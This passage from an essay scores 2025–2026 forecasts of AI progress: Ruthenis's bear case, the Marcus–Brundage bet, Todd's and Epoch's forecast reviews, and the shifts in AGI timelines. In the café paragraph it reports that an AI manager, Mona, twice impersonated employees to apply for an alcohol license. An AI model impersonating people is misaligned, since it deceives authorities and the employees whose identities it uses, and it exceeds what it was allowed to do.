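Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI alignment on LessWrong, published *A Bear Case* in March 2025. Its predictions are unusually specific for a doubter's:

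| Prediction | What had happened by December 2026 | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| RL will make models reliable tools for some fixed tasks | Widespread use of coding agents | Right |
| The same models will fail when moved outside those tasks | Mixed results on office work and business | Open |
| Models will probably beat the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2025 | About 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 | Wrong (too early) |
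| Longer reasoning will probably not lead to mathematics being "solved" | Proofs of several famous conjectures | Mostly wrong |
| Models up to GPT-6 will bring only subtle improvements | Large gains in mathematics and programming | Wrong |
| Reports of AI innovating by itself will prove misleading or cherry-picked | OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture held up | Wrong |
| This approach will not produce broad agents or autonomous star engineers by the 2030s | Months of easily checked programming, but poor judgment | Open |
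| A different approach will lead to AGI, probably in the 2030s | – | Open |

The prediction about GPT-6 deserves some leniency because Ruthenis was thinking of models improved mainly by larger pretraining, and the models that now have those names have also had a great deal of RL. But he expected little from RL as well, so the results of combining the two should have surprised him.

The second prediction in the table is the most important one for RLVR, but it is hard to score. Wiblin reviewed evidence on both sides in July 2026. On GDPval, OpenAI's set of well-specified tasks from 44 professions, the best models beat human professionals about 40% of the time in September 2025. By mid-2026, graders preferred the human's answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time, but these graders were AI models. Well-specified tasks are also only a small part of a job.

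Andon Labs ran a more realistic test by putting an AI manager, Mona, in charge of a café in Stockholm. Mona hired two baristas, arranged electricity and broadband, and sold about $10,000 of coffee and pastries. It also ordered 120 eggs for a café with no way to cook them, and twice impersonated employees to apply for an alcohol license. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. Most new cafés run by people also fail, so this wasn't a complete failure, but Mona performed far below what the same generation of models could do in software.

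Ruthenis's prediction also has a loophole. If a company builds training environments for café management and its next model runs a café at a profit, he could call running a café one more fixed task. Only success on work that no model had been trained to do would refute him, and outsiders rarely know what companies have trained their models to do.

He was more open to being proven wrong about mathematics. He wrote that if AI solved it, he wouldn't know how to estimate the consequences, and the rest of his predictions might be invalid. AI hasn't solved mathematics, but the proofs of 2026 went much further than he expected, so by his own reasoning he should now have less confidence in the predictions that are still open. He could still argue, as he did in the essay, that proving conjectures faster may not produce new paradigms, because even in mathematics it's hard to verify whether an idea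 is promising.

### Marcus's bet with Brundage

The best-designed bet has a year left to run. On December 30, 2024, Marcus and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, listed ten tasks in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* Brundage bet that AI would be able to do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, and Marcus bet that it wouldn't. The loser will donate to a charity of the winner's choice, $2,000 if Marcus loses and $20,000 if Brundage does. At those odds, Brundage would need to be about 91% confident of winning to consider the bet fair (20,000 / 22,000).

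Ordinary adults might manage four of the tasks, such as following the plot of a new film or learning a new video game within hours. The expert tasks are writing legal briefs without inventing cases and writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description. The rest, which would challenge the best people in their fields, are writing Pulitzer-caliber books and Oscar-caliber screenplays, making Nobel-caliber discoveries, and translating published proofs into a form that a computer can check. A panel of judges will decide whether each task is feasible with roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort. Companies may adapt a system to a task, but ten entirely separate systems wouldn't count.

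Brundage loses if AI fails at more than two tasks, so Marcus wins if it fails at the books, the screenplays and the scientific discoveries, even if it does everything else perfectly. Those three are also the hardest tasks on the list for a program to grade, so the bet has become a fairly good test of whether progress extends beyond verifiable work, perhaps without either man intending it. Translating proofs, by contrast, looked very hard in 2024 and now looks achievable after the enormous formal proofs of 2026, though the AI has to succeed on all 20 test papers.

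Forecasters initially gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning, according to Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, but that estimate is now old. A win for Marcus wouldn't establish a permanent gap in AI's abilities, because AI could still write a great screenplay in 2028.

### How believers and other forecasters did

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records in geopolitical forecasting, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what company leaders expected within six months happened in six to 18 months.

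| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming contests) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

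The largest error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem such as a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. Claude and Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, in November 2026. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. When Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted such progress in July 2025, Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

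Todd says he underestimated progress partly because he was unsure whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, and he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also hadn't appreciated that, on a logarithmic trend, a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%.

But Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts in a different survey were close to the results on most benchmarks. Respondents predicted 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7%. Their only large error was on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where they expected 62% and models scored 82%.

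The AI 2027 scenario also did well, but it was too optimistic about some things. It predicted that coding agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, and Wyeth pointed out that the best score was still about 81% that December. But it underestimated revenue, forecasting $38 billion for the largest company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year. Todd cites an estimate that events have moved 70–90% as fast as in the scenario.

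Anthropic made the boldest of the companies' forecasts when it predicted "powerful AI", roughly Amodei's country of geniuses, by early 2027, a date that is now close. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave the company credit for making a prediction but argued that it was unlikely to come true, and called for intermediate predictions that could be checked sooner. Anthropic's own estimate that Claude led 26% of its research and development in August 2026 suggests that powerful AI will probably arrive later than predicted.

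These scores count heavily against doubters who expected progress in general to slow down. They bear much less on the corrected plateau view, because nearly all the forecasts were about revenue or benchmarks that a program can grade. Nobody in 2025 seems to have asked superforecasters when a model would choose research directions as well as a good scientist. Todd and most forecasters correctly expected little change in employment or GDP by now.

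### Why timelines lengthened in 2025 and shortened in 2026

Expectations for AGI swung twice in this period, and RLVR was involved both times. When o1 and o3 arrived, many people hoped that RL on mathematics and code would make models better at everything else. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, Wiblin (January 2026) says this hope had faded by the second half of 2025. Reasoning models were much better at logic but still couldn't reliably book a flight. A senior employee at an AI company told him that this had basically ruled out one path to very rapid progress.

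Other reasons for pessimism included Ord's estimates of the cost of RL and the lack of visible progress on continual learning. AI 2027 also revised its model to account for improvements becoming harder to find, which pushed its dates back by one to two years. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the expected date for AGI moved from July 2031 to November 2033 during 2025.

Opinion was already changing when Wiblin published. Claude Opus 4.5 had persuaded many programmers that they could leave an agent alone with a substantial project. Karpathy had dismissed agents as "slop" in October 2025, but two months later he was describing them as a powerful alien tool. In his July review, Wiblin wrote that his timelines had shortened by about a year. He cited useful agents, fast-growing revenue, faster research at Anthropic, the jump in capabilities with Claude Mythos, and evidence that longer thinking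 was cheaper than he had believed. The trial businesses were his main reason for caution.

As far as Wiblin could tell, companies had made no progress on continual learning or world models, the supposed obstacles to useful agents. The best explanation he had found for agents becoming useful anyway was that more scaling and more RL had worked again. This counts against the view that useful agents required a new idea.

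The pessimists of 2025 read the evidence on transfer correctly, but they were wrong to infer that weak transfer meant slow progress. Wiblin attributed the new agents' abilities to Anthropic training its models specifically to work autonomously, not to skills spreading from mathematics. A company can compensate for weak transfer by training on the next task directly, if it can build the environment and grade the result. Wiblin considers it unknown how much RLVR improves work that can't be checked, and lists this among the four main disagreements between people who expect superintelligence in 2028 and those who expect it 15 or more years from now.

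### Which doubters have named a test

Wyeth named a number and changed his mind when models passed it. He also had a standard for original insight, and he had been dismissing reports of AI proofs for reasons such as a person having done much of the steering or the result not being new. In December 2025 he wrote that GPT-5.2's solution to an open problem in learning theory might be the first to meet his standard.

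When a reader asked Ruthenis what would change his mind, he pointed to a list. The reader summarized it as finishing Pokémon on the first try, solving programming, and making human decision-makers unnecessary. He or she objected that a model that did these things would practically be AGI already. Another commenter defended the list because people had once thought chess required general intelligence too, but conceded that with tests this demanding, we might not know AGI was close until the last moment.

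Byrnes has predicted the result of the linear algebra experiment, which someone could run now. He also says language models will never build a billion-dollar company without human help. Benson-Tilsen's test, whether mathematicians adopt the concepts in an AI's proof, could take years. Marcus's prediction has a deadline and judges. In their 2026 statements, LeCun, Sutton and Mitchell mostly describe deficiencies, without saying what result by what date would show they were wrong.

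Wiblin, who leans towards the believers, has named two observations that would move him further in that direction. One is a model having a sudden insight that changes how a whole problem is understood, since companies don't reward that directly. The other is an AI-run shop competing successfully with human managers. Andon Labs has such a shop in San Francisco, and its balance fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months.
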